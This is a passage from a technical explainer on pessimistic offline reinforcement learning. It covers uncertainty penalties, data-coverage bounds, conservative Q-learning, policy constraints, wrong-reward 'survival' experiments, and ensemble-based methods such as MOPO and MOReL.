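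Q̂_h(s, a) = estimate of [ r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) ] − Γ_h(s, a)

The term in the middle, called a backup, estimates the target of the Bellman update by fitting it to the recorded data. The algorithm subtracts the penalty and clips the result to between 0 and the number of steps left. The agent's policy takes the action with the highest Q̂, and that value becomes V̂_h(s), which the algorithm then uses at step h − 1.

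The guarantee needs Γ to be what Jin and colleagues call a ξ-uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random data,

| estimated backup − true backup | ≤ Γ_h(s, a) for every s, a and h at once

Both backups contain the agent's own V̂_{h+1}, so Γ only has to cover the error from predicting one step ahead. Earlier rounds of the algorithm have already subtracted penalties for errors at later steps.

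The margins need to hold for all state–action pairs at once because the agent searches for high estimates. If the agent had a separate 95% margin for each of 1,000 pairs, about 50 of the margins could be too small, and the agent would favour any of those pairs whose values were overestimated. The Hoeffding penalty grows slowly with the number of actions, which appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 2 actions to 2,000 raises the penalty by about 60%.

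If Γ is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, the loss from any starting state is at most

2 × E[ Γ_1(s_1, a_1) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H) ]

where the expectation follows the path of the best policy through the real environment. Suppose a task has 10 steps, so that the most an agent could earn is 10. If the penalties along the best policy's path average 0.05, the agent loses at most 1. If they average 0.5, the bound is 10 and is useless.

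Jin and colleagues require the records to come from the environment in which the agent will act, but whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially. The main difficulty is finding a valid Γ that is also small.

### Penalties for tables and for linear features

When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the penalty in Jin and colleagues' method is

Γ_h(s, a) = β / √(N_h(s, a) + 1)

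where N_h(s, a) is the number of times the records contain action a in state s at step h, and β is a scaling factor. A hundred times as many visits make the penalty roughly ten times smaller, as with A and B.

Most realistic problems have too many states for the records to contain each one repeatedly, so the agent has to generalise. Jin and colleagues work this out for linear environments, where a known function φ(s, a) turns each state and action into a list of d numbers, called features, and both expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty becomes

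Γ_h(s, a) = β × √( φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ )

Λ_h is the d × d identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded state–action pairs at step h. It measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space.

For example, suppose d is 2 and the records contain 99 cases with features (1, 0) and 3 cases with features (0, 1). Λ then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square root is 0.1 for the common case and 0.5 for the rare one. For an action with features (0.6, 0.8), which appears nowhere in the records, the square root is about 0.40. The agent can quantify its uncertainty about this action because the action shares features with recorded cases. A table is the special case in which each state–action pair has its own feature, so data on one pair give no information about another.

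In Bayesian linear regression with a standard prior and noise of variance 1, the square root is also the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the prediction, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

The factor β turns this into a valid margin. Jin and colleagues set it to c × d × H × √ln(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded episodes, and leave the constant c unspecified. The tabular algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues has an explicit constant. Its penalty is the largest possible value times √(L/N), where L is 2,000 times a logarithm and N is the number of visits to a state–action pair in the part of the data that a single update uses. If that logarithm is 10, the penalty exceeds the whole range of possible values until N reaches 20,000. Constants this large make the proof work but are impractical, and the two-action example shows that simply choosing a smaller one is dangerous.

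The method can be improved only so far. Jin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is a linear environment and a dataset for which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the sum of those square roots along the best policy's path. Their upper bound matches this lower bound up to the factor β. Unlike the spurious correlation, which came from how the agent used the data, the uncertainty about the best policy is therefore a limit of the data themselves.

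### What the records have to cover

The bound has no terms for state–action pairs that the best policy never visits. If the records contain 10,000 visits to each pair on the best policy's path and only one visit to every other pair, the bound is as good as if they contained 10,000 visits to every pair. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the agent does about as well as if someone had told it in advance which part of the data mattered.

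Earlier theory required data with much broader coverage. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, point to fitted Q-iteration, a classic offline method whose guarantee needs data that cover every possible policy. Hospital records are unlikely to meet this requirement, because doctors would have to have tried bad treatments on many patients. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest, starting with coverage of every reachable state and action and ending with coverage of a single optimal policy. They describe the last as arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning of the best achievable value.

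Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage of a single policy with a number, C*. For each state–action pair, they divide the share of time the best policy spends there by the pair's share of the records. C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10% of its time giving a certain treatment to a certain kind of patient, and this combination makes up 1% of the records, the ratio is 10. Records of an expert who always acts optimally have a C* of 1. The equivalent number for all policies is the largest ratio for any policy, so one pointless action that appears once in 100,000 records could make it 100,000.

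For a single repeated decision, the pessimistic agent's expected loss shrinks like √(C*/N), where N is the number of records, leaving aside logarithms. Ten times worse coverage therefore calls for ten times as much data. For tasks with many steps, their bound is

√( S × C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

where S is the number of states. The discount factor makes this very demanding. With 100 states, a C* of 2 and γ = 0.99, and ignoring constants, the agent would need about two trillion records to bring the bound down to 1, when the most it could earn is 100. This is partly slack in the proof. The matching lower bound has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵ and allows for success with around 100 million records, which is still a lot for an environment with only 100 states.

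An agent cannot calculate C*, because it does not know the best policy. But the records always cover the policy that produced them. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) prove that their pessimistic agent's loss relative to this policy shrinks like 1/√N, with no assumption about coverage. For example, an agent that learns from enough records of doctors treating patients should do about as well as those doctors, or better. It can do better because the doctors chose some good actions and some bad ones, and it can learn from the rewards which were which.

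Pessimism cannot compensate for recorded data that do not cover a good policy at all. C* is then infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

### Pessimism without a penalty at every state

A penalty at every state can be too cautious. Suppose a policy leads to state X half the time and to state Y the other half. The data show that one of these states is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If each state is bounded separately, both lower bounds must be 0, so the policy appears to be worth 0 even though it is worth 0.5 in either case.

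Xie and colleagues avoid this by applying pessimism only once, at the initial state. For each policy, they consider all the value functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded data, and take the lowest value that any of them assigns to the initial state. The agent then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In the example, both possible value functions assign 0.5 to the initial state, so the pessimistic estimate equals the policy's true value. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly takes the worst case over whole world-models.

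This method does not need an uncertainty quantifier, which Xie and colleagues describe as highly nontrivial to obtain for general function classes. In linear problems with few actions, it also reduces the data needed by a factor of about d. But the agent would have to evaluate every policy in turn. Xie and colleagues offer a more practical algorithm, but its bound on the loss shrinks like N^(−1/5) instead of N^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much.

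Both versions assume that the class of value functions contains a good approximation to the true value function of each policy. They also assume that the class is nearly closed under Bellman updates, so that updating any function in the class gives something close to another function in the class. Uehara and Sun point out that making the class slightly larger can violate this second assumption, called Bellman completeness. A bigger neural network might therefore satisfy it less well than a smaller one.

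Uehara and Sun drop this assumption by learning a model of the environment. Their agent considers every transition model close enough to the one that best fits the data, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case across those models. The method needs the true model to be in the model class, which they acknowledge is usually a stronger requirement than having the true value function in a function class. In return, the agent can compete with any policy that the data cover, including policies that depend on the whole history.

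When states are continuous, as with camera images or blood pressure readings, ratios like C* can quickly become so large that the guarantee means nothing. For several kinds of structured environment, Uehara and Sun also replace these ratios with measures of whether the policy stays within the directions of feature space that the data cover. In one of these results, the agent has to learn the relevant features itself. This is closer to what deep reinforcement learning does, though the guarantee still requires that the environment has such a structure and that the model class contains the true model.

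### Is pessimism the best rule?

Jin and colleagues' lower bound might suggest that pessimism is the uniquely right way to learn from records. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argue that it is not. They study a single decision with a fixed number of trials for each action, and compare rules that score each action by

average reward + α/√N(a)

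The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when it is zero, and optimistic when it is positive. They prove that over a wide range of α on both sides of zero, the worst-case loss is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. An optimistic agent, which favors actions with hardly any data, therefore meets this worst-case standard as well as a pessimistic agent does.

The rules' worst cases are similar because the least-tried action determines them. When B has only four trials, the outcome in some problems depends entirely on whether B is better than A, and no rule can determine that from four trials. Every rule therefore does badly on at least one such problem.

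Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best on every individual problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is many times that of another reasonable rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase. Pessimism does well when the records contain many trials of at least one good action, while optimism does well when they contain many trials of all the bad actions, because the agent can then rule them out.

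Real records are more likely to suit pessimism, because people seldom try every bad action many times while neglecting the good ones. Pessimism usually has the advantage even if chance decides which actions get many trials. With ten actions, of which a random five have plenty of data, Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that the pessimistic rule has a smaller loss bound than the optimistic rule at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions, the formula guarantees only 50%. In their simulations, which compared actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also rose with the number of actions, to nearly all of them.

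Rashidinejad and colleagues answer this criticism by taking the worst case only over problems with the same C*, so a problem in which the best action has hardly any data no longer sets the standard for all the others. By this measure, greedy choice fails even with a C* near 1, as in their example, while the pessimistic agent's loss goes to zero. Pessimism still isn't optimal for a single repeated decision with C* below 2. The best action then makes up more than half of the records, and an agent can do far better by copying the most common action. But copying fails when there are two or more states, where the pessimistic rule is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for every C*.

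Xiao and colleagues offer a similar defence themselves. They divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, and show that the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal by this standard, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. This standard favours what pessimism is good at. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) takes their results as a sign that pessimism may have no special role in offline learning, and treats the debate as unsettled.

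Another objection is that worst cases are the wrong thing to care about. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) measures average performance over many problems drawn from a prior, and recommends the greedy rule to maximize it. A greedy Bayesian agent takes the action with the highest expected reward given the data, so no other rule can have a higher average if the prior is right. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) includes the proof.

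In the two-action example, the best choice then depends on the prior. Suppose each trial pays either 1 or 0. If every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the expected rewards are 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, so the agent should choose B. If the prior instead carries as much weight as five earlier successes and five earlier failures for each action, the expected rewards are 0.60 and 0.57, so it should choose A. An agent with a trustworthy prior that will face many small decisions has good reason to be greedy. Pessimism makes more sense in the cases that matter for safety, when nobody trusts the prior or a single bad choice would do serious damage.

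### How this compares with the formal agents

The offline guarantee limits the expected loss of reward, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem limits the chance that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event. A bound on expected loss does not distinguish small, steady losses from occasional disasters. If the best policy always earns 1, an agent with an expected loss of 0.1 might earn 0.9 every time, or it might earn 1 nine times out of ten and cause a disaster with a reward of 0 the tenth time.

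Pessimism steers the agent away from many things that have never happened. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for single decisions, an untried action gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores below any action with a decent record. But this is a side effect of the scoring, and it disappears in a state with no records, where every action gets the same score. The offline agent still picks an action there, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent could defer to its mentor.

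The two theories also differ in what they allow the agent to doubt. The tabular offline theory assumes that every trial of an action in a given state is a draw from the same distribution, so the penalty falls to almost nothing after enough trials. Cohen and Hutter's agent still takes seriously the possibility that the next trial will be the first to end in catastrophe. The offline theory excludes that possibility by assumption, which is a large part of why it can offer definite rates and an algorithm that runs on a computer, and also why it offers no protection if the environment changes after the data is collected.

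Without a mentor, the closest thing to asking for help is having people decide whether to deploy the policy. Steier recommends estimating data coverage first and, if it is poor, waiting for more data before deployment. People would make this decision once for the whole policy, so it would not help an agent that meets an unfamiliar state after deployment.

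## How does deep reinforcement learning lower value estimates without measuring uncertainty?

Deep reinforcement learning often makes an agent cautious by comparing its policy with the recorded data, without estimating how much the agent knows. Conservative Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, trains a Q-network to give lower values to the actions its policy favours and higher values to the recorded actions. Other methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions without adjusting the values.

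Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced the first approach in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They avoided uncertainty estimates because earlier offline methods that relied on them had mostly performed poorly. Rough estimates are good enough to guide exploration, but not to keep an agent away from overrated actions.

### Pushing some values down and others up

Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the usual squared error between Q(s, a) and the Bellman target, so that the network minimises

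α × [ average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All the averages are over states in the records. The weight α sets how strongly the new term pulls against the old one.

For most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues replaced the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a). This is a smooth version of the maximum, so the downward push falls mostly on the action with the highest estimate. In the earlier example, three actions have a true value of 10 and estimates of 9.1, 9.6 and 11.3. The action estimated at 11.3 receives about 77% of the push, the one at 9.6 receives 14% and the one at 9.1 receives 9%. If the recorded action is the one at 9.6, it also receives the whole upward push, so its estimate rises overall.

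That is the right correction here, but the loss would lower the estimate of 11.3 by the same amount even if it were accurate.

### Why the policy's value is a lower bound

The effect is easiest to see with a table instead of a network. Each round of training then sets

Q(s, a) ← estimated target − α × [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and π_β(a|s) is that action's share of the records for the state.

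Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 80% of the patients in some state and treatment B to 20%, and the learned policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. The policy chooses B 4 times as often as the doctors did, so B's estimated value drops by (4 − 1)α = 3α. It chooses A 0.25 times as often, so A's estimated value rises by (1 − 0.25)α = 0.75α. The average estimate over the policy's choices falls by 0.8 × 3α − 0.2 × 0.75α = 2.25α, while the average over the doctors' choices does not change.

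The fall in the policy's average value is always α × D(s), where

D(s) = Σ ( π(a|s) − π_β(a|s) )² / π_β(a|s)

and the sum is over actions. D(s) is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy copies the data. These reductions add up over future steps as the updates repeat. Kumar and colleagues prove that with high probability, for every recorded state,

learned value ≤ true value − α × (discounted sum of D) + (discounted sum of sampling errors)

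Both sums follow the policy's path. If α is large enough that the middle term outweighs the last one, the policy's learned value is a lower bound on its true value.

This bound applies to the policy's average value at each state, so single actions can still be overvalued, as A is in the example. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a simpler loss with no upward push, which gives a lower bound for every action. They preferred the average version because it underestimates less.

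In neither version does the penalty depend on the amount of evidence. Four records of A and one of B give the same penalties as 4,000 and 1,000, although the sampling error is about 32 times smaller in the second case. If the policy copies the doctors exactly, the penalty is zero even when the value estimate is based on five patients. An uncertainty quantifier, as the offline theory defines it, would have to be large there. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records, but they did not use it in their experiments.

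### How large the weight has to be, and how people set it

With unlimited data, any positive α gives a lower bound. With finite data, the theorem asks for

α > C × R_max / (1 − γ) × max over states of 1 / ( √N(s) × D(s) )

N(s) is the number of records for the state, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C is a constant that depends on how variable the environment is and how much confidence the designer wants.

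If C and R_max are 1, γ is 0.99, and the state in the example has 100 records, α must exceed about 4.4. If another state also has 100 records, with an 80–20 split between A and B, and the policy chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, D is only 0.0625 and α must exceed 160. The same α applies to every state, so it must be large enough for the worst one. In the first state, an α of 160 would lower the value estimate for B by 480, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller α might work, though the theorem does not provide one. With camera images or joint angles, nearly every state appears only once, so the condition requires an even larger α.

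In practice, people choose α by other means. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 when the agent learned from 20% of a large set of recorded play, 1 with 10% and 4 with 1%. The theorem also calls for a larger α with less data, but they did not calculate these values from it. For simulated robots, they set a limit τ on how far the smooth maximum of Q may exceed the average Q of recorded actions. Training raises α while the gap is above τ and lowers it toward zero otherwise. They set τ to 10 for simulated walking and running and to 5 for kitchen tasks and a robotic hand. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the purpose is to keep the values conservative without making them uselessly pessimistic. The method limits the gap but does not compare it with actual errors.

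When the policy is learning too, the theorem requires both a large α and a policy that changes slowly relative to the Q-function, so Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the Q-function's. They extended the lower bound to linear functions and to networks that behave almost linearly during a single training step, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

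Experiments tested the bound on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The predicted value, averaged over recorded states, was below the policy's actual return by 43, 11 and 7 points, while the loss without the upward push underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble gave values that were far too high. The method therefore produced low estimates on average, using a weight that was not derived from the theorem. An average over recorded states can't show whether the bound held at each state, or at the unfamiliar states that matter most for safety.

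### Keeping the policy near the data instead

Another of Kumar and colleagues' theorems makes conservative Q-learning look less like a value method. In the table setting, the resulting policy is the one that maximises

return in an environment rebuilt from the records − α / (1 − γ) × average D

The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty for each departure from the recorded behaviour. Several other methods penalize these departures directly.

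TD3+BC, from 2021, trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, π(s)) − w × ( π(s) − a )²

where a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's action and w is a weight. The second term is behaviour cloning, which means imitating the data. Suppose the actions are steering angles, the recorded angle is 2 degrees, and the Q-network predicts one extra point for each degree to the right. With w at 0.5 the policy steers to 3 degrees, and with w at 0.05 it steers to 12. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this as imposing pessimism implicitly. ReBRAC, a 2023 refinement, puts a behaviour-cloning term in the policy's objective and another, with its own weight, in the Bellman target, so it does lower some values.

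Implicit Q-learning, also from 2021, does not evaluate unrecorded actions. It replaces the maximum in the Bellman update with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. If two recorded actions are equally common and worth 0 and 10, the ordinary average is 5, the 0.7 expectile is 7 and the 0.9 expectile is 9. The agent therefore learns the value of choosing well among the recorded actions. The final policy imitates these actions, giving more weight to those with better estimated results. *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes this as another form of pessimism, one that does not explicitly penalize actions.

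Constraining the policy can fail if the Q-network remains wrong. Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR, an older method that constrains the policy, on recordings of an expert Hopper policy. The highest Q-value among randomly chosen actions was above the Q-value of the recorded action, and the gap grew during training. Eventually the policy's performance collapsed. With conservative Q-learning, the highest Q-value among random actions stayed below that of the recorded action, and performance did not collapse.

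The strength of the constraint is also hard to choose. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tight constraint makes the agent copy the faults of whoever produced the data, while a loose one lets it again choose actions whose value it overestimates.

Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning), a 2023 variant of conservative Q-learning, stops pushing value estimates down once they reach the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. "Calibrated" here means that the learned value of the policy is at least as high as the reference policy's value, not that stated uncertainty matches actual errors. This floor helps when the agent continues learning by interaction, because an agent whose values are far too low may abandon a good policy as soon as some worse action turns out better than predicted.

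### Is value pessimism still in use?

The methods of 2020 to 2023 are now mostly starting points and baselines, but researchers still study explicit value pessimism. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls conservative Q-learning one of the most widely adopted baselines, and proves a new bound for a version that also keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Assuming Bellman completeness, the loss shrinks like √(C/n) if the weight on the Bellman error grows with √n, where n is the number of records and C measures how well they cover the best policy.

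*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) applies the method to an agent that retrieves documents for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) extends conservative estimation to targets that span several recorded steps. This brings the learned values closer to those of the policy that collected the data, reduces excessive pessimism, and outperforms single-step methods on a standard benchmark.

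Other recent work focuses on the policy. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps standard value estimation and changes only the term that ties the policy to the data. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names policy constraints as one of the field's two dominant ideas and notes that they already make an agent somewhat pessimistic. Many methods combine policy constraints with penalties on values. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) observes that the penalties are usually less strict, so designers often add a constraint or a conservative model. Part of the problem may also lie in how networks train. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), normalising a network's internal features or periodically resetting it could replace some of the usual restraints on Q-values.

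So policy constraints have not displaced value pessimism. If anything has changed, it is that newer methods more often try to limit the pessimism.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

The clearest evidence of what this caution does comes from agents trained on the wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, have proofs of pessimism. ATAC trains the policy against a deliberately unfavourable value function, and PSPI is the practical algorithm from Xie and colleagues' work on pessimism at the initial state.

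On these datasets, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The scores always use the true reward.

| Dataset and algorithm | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium), ATAC | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper (medium), conservative Q-learning | 44 | 53 | 85 | 55 | 37 | 89 |
| Walker (medium), ATAC | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
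| Walker (medium), conservative Q-learning | 62 | 68 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Cheetah (medium-expert), ATAC | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

The ATAC agents on Hopper did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. They also stayed upright for almost all 1,000 steps of an episode, whereas the recorded robot fell after 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. An episode ends when Hopper falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it hopped well. Pessimism pushes the agent to stay where it has data for as long as possible, which requires it to keep hopping. Even negating the reward may not change this. If the reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100, but in Li and colleagues' setup the estimate for an unfamiliar state could go as low as −200. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent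 approximately maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the data in the long run.

Imitation alone doesn't have this effect. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, Li and colleagues cut short every recorded path that touched the lava. An imitating agent failed, but Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration algorithm reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, because it assigned higher values to paths that led to a long recorded future.

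The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. Every Cheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, whether the robot runs well or badly, and ATAC with wrong rewards scored below the recorded behaviour. More varied data also weakened the effect, because they contain more ways to survive without doing the task. On a mixed Hopper dataset, ATAC scored 102 with the true reward and 48 with the negated one.

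Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on Walker, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues had also deleted the recorded moments when the robot fell. When they deleted those moments but kept the true reward, conservative Q-learning scored 2 instead of 81, while ATAC still scored 86. They suspect that training becomes unstable when the data doesn't show attempts ending. They also don't prove that the survival effect occurs for conservative Q-learning, as they do for some other algorithms.

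Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of pessimism. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tested up to four settings and picked the one that scored best on the real task, then trained ten new agents with it. A designer who had only the wrong reward could not have made this choice, so the experiments show that a suitable level of pessimism often exists, but not that such a designer would find it.

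### Safe only if the precedents are

Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is intrinsically safe when the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay within those states. They tested this on 16 datasets in which simulated vehicles incur costs for unsafe behaviour, deleting every recorded step with a cost and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They counted an agent as safe if its total cost was at most about 34.

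ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset, which used all the data and the cost labels, met it on 7. This is impressive for algorithms that don't take cost into account. But on the four tasks of driving in circles, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, even though its data contained no costly steps. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, as the specialised algorithms also struggled. Their theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which these results suggest can be serious.

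These agents learn something like the avoidance of new events that Cohen and Hutter prove for their formal agent, but any event in their data counts as a precedent, even a bad one. Li and colleagues had to delete the falls from the Hopper data because an agent could otherwise have stayed within its data by falling over. A person therefore had to know in advance that falling was bad and recognise it in the records. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need anyone to identify bad events for it, provided its mentor sets no bad precedents.

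Insensitivity to the reward can also be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic agent may pick up social biases from its data that changing the rewards may not remove. If doctors in the records almost never gave a certain treatment to one group of patients, raising the reward for giving it to them may not make the agent do so.

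## How is disagreement within an ensemble turned into a penalty?

Ensemble methods train several networks on the same records and penalise an action more when the networks disagree about it. They are meant to be more selective than conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value of an unrecorded action whether or not a network could predict its results well. Model-based ensemble methods train the networks to predict what happens next and subtract the penalty from the reward, while value-based ones train several Q-networks and subtract it from the estimated value. The theory behind both kinds of method requires a penalty at least as large as the true error, but nobody has proved that the penalties used in practice are large enough.

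### Penalising the reward in a learned simulator

A model-based agent uses the records to train a network that predicts the next state and reward, then practises in this learned model. The model makes a prediction for any state and action, so the agent can practise with combinations that the records do not contain. However, the agent can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by choosing a movement that the model wrongly predicts will make a robot speed up.

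Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent on a reduced reward:

r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model overestimates the expected value of the next state by G. This adds γG to the estimated return at that step. Yu and colleagues prove that the total overestimate is the discounted sum of these amounts along the agent's path through the model. If λu is at least γ|G| everywhere, the return in the penalised model is a lower bound on the real return.

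Nobody knows G, because it depends on the policy's true value function, so they bound it:

|G| ≤ r_max / (1 − γ) × total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any set of next states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the model predicts no chance that a robot will fall when the real chance is 1%. The distance is 0.01, and the penalty is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99, which cancels almost all of the maximum reward for that step.

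The resulting guarantee resembles the one Jin and colleagues proved for pessimistic value iteration. The agent's return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice the discounted sum of λu along that policy's path, although here the policy follows that path in the learned model. The guarantee also requires a similar condition, that u be at least as large as the model's error at every state and action.

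Yu and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five that predict best on held-out records. Each outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and u is the largest standard deviation among the five. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also does not strictly measure disagreement, because the penalty is large when all five networks make the same prediction that an outcome is random. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls it a "max aleatory" estimator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that methods in the style of MOPO typically use ensemble disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which describes later versions better than the original. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025)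 penalises epistemic uncertainty in this way to train policies for real robots.

Yu and colleagues also compared their penalty with ensemble disagreement, with no penalty, and with the model's actual prediction error. They could sometimes compute that error because the real environment was a simulation. Two of the four tasks were ordinary running, with the simulated Cheetah and Walker robots. In the third, a robot had to jump using records of running, and in the fourth, a robot had to run at a 30-degree angle using records of running straight ahead. The table gives average returns.

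| Penalty | Running (Cheetah) | Running (Walker) | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Actual prediction error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

Both uncertainty penalties greatly improved results on the two tasks that required going beyond the records. On ordinary running, they hardly changed Cheetah's return and raised Walker's by about a third, though Walker's results varied widely between training runs. The agent still ran fairly well when the angle was 45 degrees, but at 60 degrees it did no better than the average recording, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

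### Ending the simulation where the models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides states and actions into known and unknown. In the learned model, any unknown action sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a very low reward at every step. Yu and colleagues point out that their own softer penalty, unlike HALT, would let an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

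In the theory, a state–action pair is known only if the designer can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics is at most α. If the model starts in the right states, then for every policy,

value in the pessimistic model ≤ true value + 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × α

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 19,800α. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so an α of 0.01 allows an overestimate of up to 198, almost the full width of that range. Keeping the overestimate below 1 requires an α of about 0.00005.

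The practical version trains four networks and measures their disagreement as the largest distance between any two of their predictions. It computes this distance for every recorded state-action pair and sets a threshold at the mean plus β standard deviations. If the mean is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.04 and β is 5, the threshold is 0.30. During practice, a simulated run ends with a large negative reward if the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

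This method uses the disagreement between models as a substitute for their error. Suppose a robot would land 5 metres away, but the four networks predict 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 metres. The action counts as known because the predictions differ by at most 0.1 metres, even though they are all wrong by about 3 metres. No threshold on disagreement can detect an error that all the networks share.

Total variation is also a problem in such environments because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If the robot always lands at 2.00 metres and the model always predicts 2.01, the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible, so the theory would treat this useful prediction as unknown. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative distance that would be only 0.01 here. But it requires a limit on how sharply the value function changes between nearby states, and they say such a limit is generally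 impossible to verify.

Kidambi and colleagues checked the lower bound in experiments with four simulated robots. As training went on, the policy's return in the pessimistic model tracked its real return and never rose far above it. Without the HALT state, performance on three of the robots sometimes collapsed after a few hundred updates. These results are fairly direct evidence that the method prevents the agent from exploiting the model, though they concern average returns and not the error at each state. They also depend on settings that Kidambi and colleagues chose by running policies in the real environment.

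Researchers still build on this approach. Li and colleagues proved a guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward and whose known set is easier to construct. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated run and gives a reward of 0 from then on instead of the large negative reward. That discourages the agent only if it could otherwise expect positive rewards.

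### Taking the lowest of many critics

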